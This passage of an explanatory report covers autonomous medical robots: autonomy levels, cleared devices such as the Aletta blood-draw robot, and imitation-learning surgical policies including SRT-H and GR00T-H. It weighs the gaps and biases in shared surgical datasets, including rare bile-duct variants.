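# Autonomous medical robots that learn from shared patient data and their own sensors: safety, oversight and accountability

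## What counts as an autonomous medical robot, and where are they now?

An autonomous medical robot is a machine that performs at least one task on or for a patient without a person steering each movement. The task may be as short as drawing blood or as long as shaping a bone for an artificial hip. Most machines that hospitals call surgical robots do not meet this definition. The best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, makes no movement of its own. A surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's hands. This is teleoperation, even when the console is in another city. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes companies preparing for operations in which surgeon and patient are often hundreds of miles apart.

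Under supervised autonomy, a robot acts by itself while a person watches and can take over. A few surgical machines and a robot that draws blood already work this way.

Engineers can program a robot in advance to follow a plan and use its sensors to correct its movements, or they can train a policy, a learned program that turns the robot's current sensor readings into its next movement. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained SRT-H to do the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on pig tissue, using recordings of people doing the same steps.

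Open data are clinical recordings or records that anyone may download and reuse under a published licence. Shared data include open data as well as records that institutions exchange under access rules. Whether the training recordings come from one hospital or many, the robot may later encounter an anatomy or a type of camera that they lack. This difference between the training data and the situations the robot meets in use is called distribution shift. Researchers often test a new system ex vivo, on tissue removed from the body, before they test it in vivo, in a living animal or person. Removed tissue has no heartbeat or circulation, so success ex vivo does not establish that the system will work in vivo.

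### The scale from 0 to 5

A robot's level of autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5, describes which decisions and movements the robot makes itself. Surgery borrowed the idea from self-driving vehicles, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022). The paper also describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used these functions to describe who does what at each level.

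| Level of autonomy | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; there is no robot | Surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Filters tremor or guides the hand, while the surgeon controls every movement | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects and specifies | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
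| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient, then carries out the one the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee surgery |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan itself and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help | No FDA-cleared surgical robot by December 2023 |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure without approval and copes with every complication | None |

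The robot takes on another function at each higher level. At level 2 it carries out the procedure, but the surgeon supplies all the information it needs. At level 3 it also takes measurements from the patient's scans, proposes a plan and updates that plan from live imaging. At level 4 it also selects the plan, and the surgeon approves and supervises. At level 5 it no longer needs the surgeon's approval. The names of the levels differ a little between papers. Nagy and Haidegger use "supervised autonomy" only for level 3, although a person also supervises at levels 2 and 4.

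Lee and colleagues applied the scale to every surgical robot they could find that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between January 2015 and December 2023. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 records. Forty-two (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical testing data with their submissions, including all three at level 3. The count is nearly three years old, and a single researcher screened the records. It also leaves out machines that treat without an incision, such as robotic radiotherapy systems.

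Other writers place the same machines higher. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on operating rooms that learn, puts bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain, because the machine carries out the step that alters tissue. Lee and colleagues care more about where the plan comes from. A laser that executes a sequence after the surgeon has set its parameters fits their description of level 2, even if the surgeon does little while it fires. Their version is more useful because it ties each level to a function that an outsider can check. A claim that a device "operates at level 4" means little unless the reader knows which definition of level 4 it uses.

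The scale also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. Their level 2 includes both the Senhance system, which moves its endoscope camera automatically, and the AquaBeam, which cuts away prostate tissue with a waterjet. An error in aiming the waterjet can injure the patient, while one in aiming the camera would only delay the surgeon briefly. A level 1 robot has no autonomy and is under the surgeon's full control, but it can still do fatal damage. The scale also doesn't distinguish programmed behaviour from learned behaviour, which matters a great deal for testing.

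### Machines that already treat patients

The three level 3 robots in the 2024 review are not new. Two first obtained FDA clearance in 2011 and the third in 2015.

Think Surgical's TSolution One is the clearest case of a machine acting on tissue by itself. Its software plans a procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the plan, then watches the monitor and the cutting tool while the robot prepares the bone. Biobot's iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 mainly automates the aiming of needles for prostate biopsies. It proposes where to take samples, and the doctor can change the plan. The robot then positions a needle guide and a stopper so that several needle passes can enter through the same channel. Venus Concept's ARTAS iX takes hair follicles for transplantation. It tracks each follicle through its cameras, adjusts when the patient moves and lines up its tool at the right angle for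 that follicle.

CorPath GRX, a level 2 device, works inside blood vessels. A doctor moves its catheters and guidewires with a joystick from a remote workspace, and the robot adds automated movements to help with navigation.

These machines differ from a robot that runs a learned policy. Lee and colleagues found that most autonomy in cleared surgical robots rests on closed-loop control, in which the machine measures its position, compares it with a target and corrects the error. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, and they used it for modest tasks: matching the patient to the scan, moving the endoscope camera and taking digital measurements. Three more, including the ARTAS iX, had machine learning in their marketing but not in their FDA summary documents. A surgeon can therefore look over a bone-milling plan before the cutter starts, whereas a policy that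 produces one movement after another from camera images usually offers no complete plan to inspect.

The most important authorisation since the review is for Aletta, a blood-drawing robot from the Dutch company Vitestro. The FDA authorised it for adults in outpatient settings on 19 August 2026, the date given in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA authorizes 1st-of-its-kind blood draw robot*. In the FDA's description, the patient places an arm as the device directs, and the patient or a supervisor presses a button. Aletta looks for a vein with near-infrared light and Doppler ultrasound, using both to tell veins from arteries. If it finds no suitable vein, it does not attempt a draw. Otherwise it applies a tourniquet, prepares the skin, inserts the needle, changes the tubes, disposes of the needle and puts on a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops. Other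 sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor, who must be trained in drawing blood and may oversee up to three devices at once.

According to the FDA, Aletta succeeded at least about as often as trained staff "when it proceeds with a stick", so patients whom the device turns away do not count against its success rate. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) points out that a person still has to handle those patients. Vitestro reports a 95% success rate at the first attempt and mild adverse events in 1.3% of cases, figures that Infobae's *Un robot revoluciona la extracción de sangre* (2026) repeats.

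Aletta has had a CE mark, the approval it needs for sale in the European Union, since 2024. MedTech Dive describes the first European release as limited. Infobae reported that European hospitals were using the robot by March 2026, while American centres such as Northwestern Medicine were still running trials. Vohnoutka (2026) noted in *FDA Clears First Robot That Draws Blood On Its Own* that, even after the FDA's decision, American patients might encounter the robot in Europe before it reached laboratories at home.

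Aletta is hard to place on the surgical scale. Someone presses the button before the robot has chosen a vein, and the FDA's account describes no step where a person approves the puncture site. In that respect the device is closer to level 4 than level 3. But it stops and calls for help when conditions worsen, whereas a level 4 surgical robot should be able to finish. Aletta may therefore have more freedom to decide than a robot that mills a hip bone, in a task where a mistake usually leads to a bruise or a second needle stick.

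Robots that move an ultrasound probe over the skin, and robots that carry medicines and samples through hospital corridors, also count as autonomous medical robots when they move without a person steering them. The delivery robots don't work on patients' bodies, so the more likely harm is a collision or a late delivery. The count of 49 excludes both kinds because Lee and colleagues included only robots that handle invasive surgical instruments. Their figures therefore don't show how many of these other robots are in use.

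In June 2026, LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second FDA clearance for Dynamis, a two-armed spine robot that tracks several vertebrae at once and can use one arm to steady a vertebra while the other arm works. The company did not state the robot's level of autonomy, and these features don't establish it, since a level 1 robot could have both. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the agency published the draft in September 2026 and plans a workshop on autonomous and remote systems.

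### Why autonomy: the shortage of stroke treatment

One argument for autonomy is that it could improve the quality of care. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) lists better precision, fewer errors and improved outcomes as the hopes behind autonomous surgical robots. Another argument, which has attracted US government money, is that autonomy could give more people access to care.

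When a clot blocks a large vessel in the brain, the effective treatment is thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter through the arteries and removes the clot. *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, a programme page from the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), puts the number of eligible Americans at 335,000 a year. Only 12% of them, about 40,000 people, receive it. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform the procedure, and ARPA-H estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability.

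The programme, known as AIR, made its awards in August 2026. Seven teams share up to $175.3 million over five years, as Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reported, and each team's money depends on its meeting research milestones. Four of them are building robots to work inside blood vessels:

- Siemens Healthineers, the company behind CorPath GRX, will combine live X-ray images with navigation software that relies partly on physics and partly on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score.
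- Philips will pair a fluid-driven steerable catheter with imitation learning, the training of a policy to reproduce recorded human demonstrations.
- Magnendo, a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will steer a guidewire with a magnet that a robot moves outside the body, and will locate the wire by combining earlier scans with live ones.
- The University of California, San Diego will develop a soft robot that grows forward through the vessel until it reaches the brain.

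A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, will build a simulated testbed for those four robots and make its data and software public. The remaining two teams are working on microbots, devices small enough to travel through the body. Stanford University's microbot is a magnetic spiral that breaks up and extracts clots. The University of California, Berkeley is building a five-segment crawler to sample tissue in the sinuses and relieve pressure in the fluid-filled spaces of the brain.

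At 24 months the teams must show autonomous capabilities on a benchtop or biological model. At 60 months, which is August 2031 counting from the awards, they must show fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. The milestones do not include living patients. The work is at an early stage. Magnendo (2026), which will receive up to $32 million, cites only preclinical results, in which physicians using its system navigated faster and more consistently.

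It is not entirely clear how much autonomy the programme is paying for. ARPA-H wants robots that perform entire interventions "without direct human input". Philips, which will receive up to $33.7 million, says its technology will work under expert clinical supervision and will not replace the expert, according to IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible if "direct input" means steering, since a person can supervise without steering. Who supervises then matters a great deal, because ARPA-H attributes the shortage to too few trained surgeons as well as to distance. Teleoperation can deal with distance, but a remote specialist still steers one procedure at a time. Autonomy eases the lack of surgeons only if a less specialised person can supervise or one specialist can supervise several robots, because the number of surgeons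 remains the limit if a thrombectomy surgeon must watch each procedure from start to finish.

### Autonomy, shared data and live sensing together

Autonomous medical robots with onboard sensors are in clinical use today. Aletta and the ARTAS iX both sense the patient and act without a person operating the controls. Infobae reports that Aletta also uses artificial intelligence to confirm the vein before inserting the needle.

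Robots that learn movements from recorded procedures are at an earlier stage. One example is SRT-H, which has worked on pig tissue. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. Years of robotic bone milling do not contradict this, because the milling robots follow a plan rather than a learned policy. The AIR teams propose to combine learned navigation, live imaging and a public testbed for stroke, but they have yet to demonstrate the result.

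A robot that consults a live network of patient records while it acts would be a further step. The robots described above use the patient's own scans, which staff load beforehand, and what their sensors pick up during the procedure. Neither the FDA's account of Aletta nor ARPA-H's outline of the AIR projects mentions a live connection to patient records. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme comes closer to that idea, but it funds software rather than robots. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* describes the programme's AI agents, which adjust heart patients' medication, diet, exercise and appointments. The health system Kaiser Permanente is to embed them in its patient-record software across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. A similar link could let a blood-drawing robot allow for a blood thinner on the patient's medication list, but the robot's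 behaviour would then depend on whether that list was correct.

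## How does a robot learn from shared data and act on its sensors?

A robot learns how to move from recordings of people performing the task, not from medication lists or other written records. Researchers have so far tested surgical robots trained this way only on phantoms (artificial models of skin or organs), on pig and chicken tissue, and in live animals. Hospitals are involved mainly as a source of recordings.

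### Recording a demonstration

A demonstration combines video with kinematics, the recorded positions and movements of the robot's joints and instruments. The video usually comes from an endoscope, a camera on a tube inside the body, and sometimes also from small cameras on the robot's wrists. The video might show a gripper closing on a duct, while the kinematics record that the tip first moved 3 millimetres forward and turned ten degrees. A robot needs those measurements to repeat the action.

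A teleoperated robot measures its own joints to follow the surgeon's hands, so every operation produces kinematic data. Researchers rarely get this data, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, attribute to regulation and manufacturers' restrictions. Many groups therefore record their own in laboratories on the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the surgical robot whose controls are open to researchers. The resulting datasets have been small. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, report that for over a decade the main public collection, JIGSAWS, offered about three hours of demonstrations.

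### Training the policy to copy

Imitation learning turns each demonstration into many pairs. A pair holds what the sensors registered at one moment and what the person did next. The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights, written $\theta$. It receives the observation $o_t$ and predicts the next $H$ movements, and training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. In its simplest form the loss is

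$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t)_k-a_{t+k}\right\rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, $a_{t+k}$ is the movement the person made $k$ steps after moment $t$, and $\pi_\theta(o_t)_k$ is the policy's prediction for that step. The bars denote the distance between the two. If the surgeon moved the tip 2 millimetres and the policy predicts 1.5 in the same direction, that step adds 0.5 to the sum. In practice each movement also includes a rotation and the opening of the instrument's jaws.

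With this loss, if half the demonstrators passed a vessel on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error may run straight through the vessel. A diffusion policy gets around this by learning to remove noise from movements. During training, a program adds random noise to the recorded movements and the network learns to predict that noise. In use, the policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in several steps until a plausible movement remains, which can go left or right of the vessel but seldom through it.

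Both losses measure how closely a policy imitates the recorded person, not whether its movements are good for the patient, and closer imitation can accompany more dangerous behaviour. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, compared 31 policy designs in a simulated rabbit appendectomy. They counted a violation whenever an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point in the body wall. As they let training alter more of the image-processing network, error on held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but violations rose from 6% of runs to 69%. Nelson and colleagues also found that error on held-out recordings poorly predicted whether a policy would finish its task. Developers therefore have to run a policy, in a simulator or on a real robot, to find out how good it is.

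### Sensing, predicting and moving

Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. It takes the current sensor readings and predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the chunk, then the policy discards the rest and predicts a new one from fresh readings.

In the rabbit study, the robot's policy receives endoscope images and the angles and insertion depth of both instruments over the last 0.2 seconds. It predicts 16 steps, and the robot carries out three of them before the next prediction. The robot runs five steps a second, half the speed of the recordings, because the surgeon's hands had sometimes moved faster than the robot's speed limit. Predictions are therefore about 0.6 seconds apart, and each typically takes 24 milliseconds to compute. The controller skips the first one or two steps of each set because their time has passed before the arm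 can respond.

In the simulator, violations rose from 19% to 69% when Yee and colleagues had the robot execute one step per chunk, instead of three, before looking again. One likely reason is that successive predictions differ slightly and pull the arm back and forth. With a long chunk, however, the robot continues a movement even if the tissue has shifted.

The policy also needs some memory. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a policy that moves the endoscope on spoken command and receives only the current frame. It succeeded in all ten runs at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, in eight of ten at finding an instrument tip and at following one, and in only five of ten at levelling the horizon. Without earlier frames, the policy could not determine which way the camera had just moved or where it had already searched. Levelling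 was also difficult because the scene often gave no clear sign of which way was up.

### SRT-H: one network to instruct, another to move

Clipping and cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery involves 17 tasks in sequence, far more than a policy with a fraction of a second of memory can keep track of. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two networks. A high-level policy generates instructions in plain English, and a low-level policy turns each instruction into movements of the da Vinci's arms.

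*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper from DeepLearning.AI, gives the timing. Every three seconds the high-level policy processes the five most recent endoscope frames and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right"
- a flag that states whether the robot needs correcting

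The low-level policy receives the task instruction when the flag is off and only the correction when it is on. It combines this text with images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of movement. Because one network passes text to the other in ordinary language, a person can intervene with the same kind of correction by speaking.

The training data came from pig gallbladders outside the body. Each demonstration is one short task, so a single gallbladder supplied hundreds. The project's web page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), lists about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 gallbladders. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 from 34 gallbladders, in 17 hours of recording. The public dataset *ImitateCholec*, which covers the same clipping and cutting phase, contains over 18,000 from 34 gallbladders, in about 20 hours.

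In some of the recordings, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, with a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper, and then recorded the recovery. For training, the team set the correction flag to "true" for these recordings and "false" for the ordinary ones. Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer who described the work in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), said his team had to predict how the robot might go wrong and add those errors to the data by hand. The robot's ability to recover therefore depends heavily on which mistakes the team foresaw.

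In the test, SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. In one video, the clip applier aims at both tubes at once until the high-level policy redirects it to one. In others, the applier overshoots, or the gripper misses the gallbladder and tries again. The high-level policy chose the right next task 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction from 18 types of movement only 70% of the time. If a wrong correction has done no damage, the robot can recover because another instruction follows three seconds later.

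The team also varied the conditions by changing the robot's starting position and adding a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. The dye changed only the tissue's appearance and did not make it bleed.

Krieger divides gallbladder surgery into three parts: freeing the organ from the liver, clipping and cutting the artery and bile duct, and taking the organ out. SRT-H performed only the second, placing three clips on each tube and cutting between them. Kim and colleagues accurately describe this as "step-level autonomy". ZME Science's headline wrongly credited the robot with a "full operation", but the mistake is partly understandable because the project's own video caption calls the work a gallbladder removal procedure.

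The robot operated "without human intervention" in the sense that nobody had to correct its movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the robot paused for people to load new clips and swap the clip applier for the scissors, whereas ZME Science lists tool-switching among the robot's own achievements. The lack of corrections is more important than who changed the tools, but eight successes are still far too few to establish a low failure rate.

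The researchers compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon. Both made the movements of the procedure with instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. The robot took nearly 41% longer but moved more smoothly and over a shorter path. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly to leave time to intervene. In July 2025 he said the next step was to work on live pigs.

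### What sharing recordings adds

SRT-H learned one phase of one operation on one type of robot. A hospital with a different robot would have to record thousands of its own demonstrations, unless a policy could start from data that other groups had already collected.

Open-H-Embodiment, released in April 2026, is the largest attempt to make that possible. More than 50 institutions contributed 119 datasets, totaling 780 hours of video with matching kinematics from 20 robot platforms. Its first authors come from the chip company NVIDIA, Johns Hopkins and the Technical University of Munich, and its contributors include hospitals and robot makers such as CMR Surgical, Virtual Incision and Moon Surgical. The collection also covers robotic ultrasound (54 hours) and flexible endoscopy (30 hours).

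One contributor, CMR Surgical, supplied 489 hours, or 63% of the collection, all from operations on patients with its Versius robot. Those hours make up nearly all of the collection's 499 clinical hours. Live-animal and other in vivo recordings outside the clinical procedures total three hours.

Robots with different joints cannot copy each other's joint angles. Nelson and colleagues therefore expressed every movement as a change from the instrument tip's current position, so that "2 millimetres to the left" means the same thing on any machine. They also gave each robot configuration its own final layer in the network, because the cables that drive surgical instruments stretch and wear differently even on two robots of the same model. They limited the Versius data to 20% of training steps so that it would not dominate the rest.

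The resulting model, GR00T-H, is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements. The team further trained NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model on 601 hours of real surgical recordings from the collection, then fine-tuned it on a few hours of demonstrations for each test. They compared it with the unmodified NVIDIA model and with ACT, a much smaller imitation-learning network trained from scratch.

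Training on shared data helped, though the robot remained unreliable. On a silicone suturing pad, GR00T-H completed the full sequence from picking up the needle to tying the knot in 5 of 20 attempts. ACT, the unmodified model and a third comparison model never completed it. GR00T-H picked up the needle and passed it between grippers in all 20 attempts, but got it through the wound in only 12. It also needed fewer new recordings than ACT to get similar results. With about two hours of suturing demonstrations, GR00T-H averaged 47% across three groups of suturing tasks, close to the 50% that ACT reached with six hours. With six hours, GR00T-H reached 73%.

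The team tested GR00T-H on 29 small steps of suturing pork belly, ten times each, and it succeeded in 64% of the trials on average. The share of whole sutures it could finish may be different, because each step started afresh, whereas errors accumulate in a continuous procedure. The model never failed at picking up the needle or at the three knot-tying steps, but in the two thread-cutting steps it succeeded only two and three times out of ten.

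Nelson and colleagues also used the collection to train a simulator. Given one video frame and a list of movements, it generates video of what would happen next, for nine types of robot. A developer could use it to reject bad policies before testing on a real robot, as the team did with an earlier simulator while building GR00T-H. The generated video matched real recordings less well for tissue than for benchtop scenes. Even when the pixels match closely, the simulated tissue may not give way as real tissue would.

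#### Recovering movements from video

Surgical videos are plentiful, but few come with recorded kinematics, so Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the missing movements from the videos themselves. Their program places a three-dimensional model of the instrument in a guessed position, draws the resulting image, and compares it with the real frame. It then adjusts the guess until the appearance and outline match, with a penalty for jerky changes between frames. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera, so the program reduces the depth error with a fixed correction worked out on simulated images. The change in position from one frame to the next becomes the movement label.

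These labels are rough. The estimated position and orientation were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres and 4 degrees for a needle driver, and 9.5 millimetres and 7 degrees for curved scissors. Those errors are too large for steering an instrument, but training uses only the change between frames, so an error that stays constant cancels out.

To limit the harm from bad labels, Chen and colleagues mixed the videos with accurately labelled phantom recordings and gave the videos half the weight:

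$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{phantom}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$$

They then ran each policy 20 times per setting on a da Vinci research robot. The table gives the number of successes out of 20 for ACT and GR00T-H.

| Task and setting | ACT, phantom data only | ACT, with videos | GR00T-H, phantom data only | GR00T-H, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pick-up, suture pad | 17 | 17 | 19 | 17 |
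| Needle pick-up, pig liver and gallbladder | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Needle pick-up, chicken breast with fake blood | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Cutting, gallbladder phantom | 16 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Cutting, pig gallbladder, usual layout | 3 | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| Cutting, pig gallbladder, unusual layout | 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A policy's success rate could fall from 80% on a phantom to 15% on real tissue, an example of distribution shift. Across all the policies tested, adding videos raised the success rate on pig tissue by 29 percentage points for needle pick-up and 42 for cutting in the usual layout. The gain was 23 points in the unusual layout, where the duct and artery had swapped sides or were still partly covered.

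Two further tests support this explanation. Doubling the number of phantom demonstrations for needle pick-up did not help on tissue, so the gain did not come simply from having more data. Chen and colleagues also kept the videos but replaced their rough movement estimates with zeros. The average gain on animal tissue shrank from 16.7 points to 2.5, so most of the gain came from those estimates.

The cutting result is less general than it looks because the cutting videos came from *ImitateCholec*, which contains laboratory recordings of pig gallbladders, and the test also used pig gallbladders. The needle videos came from more varied surgical collections, and the gain there was smaller.

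The table also gives an independent measure of how much Open-H-Embodiment helps. With only phantom demonstrations, GR00T-H picked up the needle from pig tissue eight times and ACT did so once, presumably because GR00T-H had already trained on other groups' recordings of tissue. It had almost no advantage in cutting. Yee and colleagues got a worse result when they fine-tuned GR00T-H for their simulated appendectomy. None of 24 saved versions closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue, while their own, smaller policy completed the approach in 81% of runs. Their policy had an advantage because the simulator gave it the correct phase of the operation, which GR00T-H did not receive. Still, a model trained on hundreds of hours of surgery did not transfer easily to a new procedure on unfamiliar equipment.

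### From hand-held instruments to live rabbits

Most keyhole surgery still uses hand-held instruments, which don't record their movements. Yee and colleagues, from Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota, built a small sensor unit that clips to the instrument's shaft outside the body. Because the instrument pivots where it enters the abdomen, it can only tilt in two directions, rotate and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the tilt and rotation, a light-based distance sensor measures the depth, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. In a bench test, the depth error was 1.4 millimetres, far smaller than with video-based methods.

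Timing mattered as much as accuracy. In the first version of the unit, the depth reading lagged the real movement by about 350 milliseconds and the angle readings by only 25. A policy trained on the uncorrected recordings lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated runs. After the team shifted each signal back by its own delay, the rate rose to 81%.

A surgeon then operated on four live rabbits with these instruments. Each demonstration was one attempt at the appendectomy, usually a rehearsal of the cut with the electric current off. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 849 demonstrations totaling a little over two hours. They trained a diffusion policy on these from scratch.

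On one day in 2026, the policy operated on four other live rabbits by controlling two general-purpose robot arms that held ordinary surgical instruments. In three of the rabbits, it approached, grasped and lifted the appendix, then cut it with electric current. This took between 15 and 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments during that time. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

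Robots had already performed surgical tasks in live animals. The STAR robot had joined sections of intestine using engineered plans and markers on the tissue, and Long and colleagues had trained policies in simulation to hold tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips. According to Yee and colleagues, theirs was the first learned policy to fire an electrosurgical instrument in a live animal. Current could flow only if several conditions were met, including closed jaws, two consecutive activation signals from the policy and an operator's interlock.

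The surgeon still placed the instruments, checked their starting positions against those in the demonstrations, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the policy which of four phases the operation had reached. The team had trained a network to identify the phase from the video, but with the endoscope they used that day, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. SRT-H's high-level policy had done the comparable job almost perfectly, but on removed tissue and with different equipment. Yee and colleagues therefore call their result shared autonomy and do not claim full autonomy.

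The fourth run failed before the policy moved anything. A robot arm can hold an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in several ways, and the left arm's joints were bent awkwardly at the handover. A separate program that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm, and the team finished the operation by hand. The handover and the arm's controller caused the failure, so the run is not evidence of how well the policy would have operated on that rabbit.

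Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the robot worked. Training first on 533 demonstrations from rabbit cadavers reduced the final policy's prediction error when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when they used all of them. However, they had already found prediction error misleading, and they did not test a cadaver-only policy in a live rabbit.

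## What can go wrong in the shared data?

A policy that learns by imitation can reproduce the gaps and mistakes in its recordings. Much of the research on surgical video concerns software that only marks the picture, for example by colouring the bile duct on a monitor. If that software colours the wrong duct, the surgeon can ignore it. If a policy makes the same mistake, the robot may clip the wrong duct before anyone can stop it. When several groups train on the same dataset, its defects can appear in all their robots.

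### Few hospitals and few kinds of operation

*Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 studies of software that interprets video of keyhole abdominal surgery. In 133 (71%), all the data came from a single institution, and the median study had 40 patients. Gallbladder removal was the subject of 111 studies. Of the studies that used public data, 56% relied on Cholec80, a dataset of gallbladder operations from one centre, or on its derivatives.

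Larger collections are broader but still uneven. *SurgAtlas* (2026) contains 15,291 videos from 18 surgical specialties, yet five specialties supply about 70% of them. In Open-H-Embodiment, the collection used to train the GR00T-H model, four common operations make up about three-quarters of the 780 hours.

To test a robot under conditions missing from its suturing demonstrations, Nelson and colleagues gave it a new wound layout and changed the lighting. The small ACT network, which had trained only on those demonstrations, averaged 5% success across three groups of suturing tasks, down from about 50% under familiar conditions. GR00T-H, which had wider training, fell from about 73% to 54%. When policies trained only on phantoms failed, Chen and colleagues saw instruments reach for the needle at the wrong depth and scissors approach the wrong tube.

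The condition of the equipment matters too. During Nelson and colleagues' tests, the instruments wore down, and the team had to replace wrist cameras with slightly different ones. ACT then performed below its published results. A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) therefore covers the make of the devices, the surgeon's technique and the type of hospital, as well as the patient's age, anatomy and earlier operations.

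### A variant that 2% of patients have

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which connect the gallbladder to the bile system and the blood supply. The ducts that drain the liver must stay intact, but in some patients one of them, an aberrant right hepatic duct, runs through the small area where the surgeon is working.

*Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues, 2026) pooled surgeons' observations from 9,618 operations. The aberrant duct appeared in 1.03% of patients (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 2.72%). Each variant of this kind is rare, but in total about 11% of patients had some variation from the typical cystic duct. *Anatomical variations of cystic artery, cystic duct, and gall bladder* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the same share,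 11.4%, at one Indian hospital.

Suppose that 2% of patients have a particular variant and that a dataset contains 100 operations chosen at random. Each operation has a 98% chance of not showing the variant, so the probability that none of them shows it is

$$(1-0.02)^{100}=0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$$

The dataset has a further 27% chance of containing exactly one example, which is hardly enough to learn from. With 40 operations, the median in Carstens and colleagues' review, the chance of no example rises to 45%. A developer would need 149 operations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

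Now suppose that the dataset has no example of the variant and the robot operates on 1,000 patients, about 20 of whom have it. The policy was trained only on examples of people clipping and cutting the tubes in this area, never leaving one alone, so it may well clip and cut the extra duct. If it does so in half of these patients, it injures ten people, or 1% of the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues put the rate of bile duct injury from all causes in ordinary keyhole surgery at 0.3% to 0.7%. To match the lower figure, the robot could injure no more than three of the 20, even if it made no mistakes in the other 980. A robot that failed in all 20 could still have a 98% success rate overall.

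These injuries are serious. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* describes three patients with damage to ducts from the right side of the liver. In two of the patients, surgeons had to repair the duct and leave a tube in it.

Human surgeons miss variants too, and misidentified anatomy causes more than 90% of bile duct injuries. Their main protection is a rule called the critical view of safety. Before cutting, the surgeon clears the area of fat and fibrous tissue, frees the lower third of the gallbladder, and checks that exactly two structures enter it. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite an injury rate of 0.09% when surgeons achieve this view. The rule works even for a surgeon who has never seen the variant. A policy trained to copy clipping and cutting does not learn the rule unless its developers build it in or the recordings show surgeons applying it.

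### Easy cases and successful ones

The calculation assumed a random sample, but surgical recordings are rarely random samples. According to *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, most datasets contain mainly planned, uncomplicated operations, with very few cases of severe inflammation or aberrant anatomy. If a hospital leaves out half of the operations that show the 2% variant, the chance that a dataset of 100 operations contains no example of it rises from 13% to 36%.

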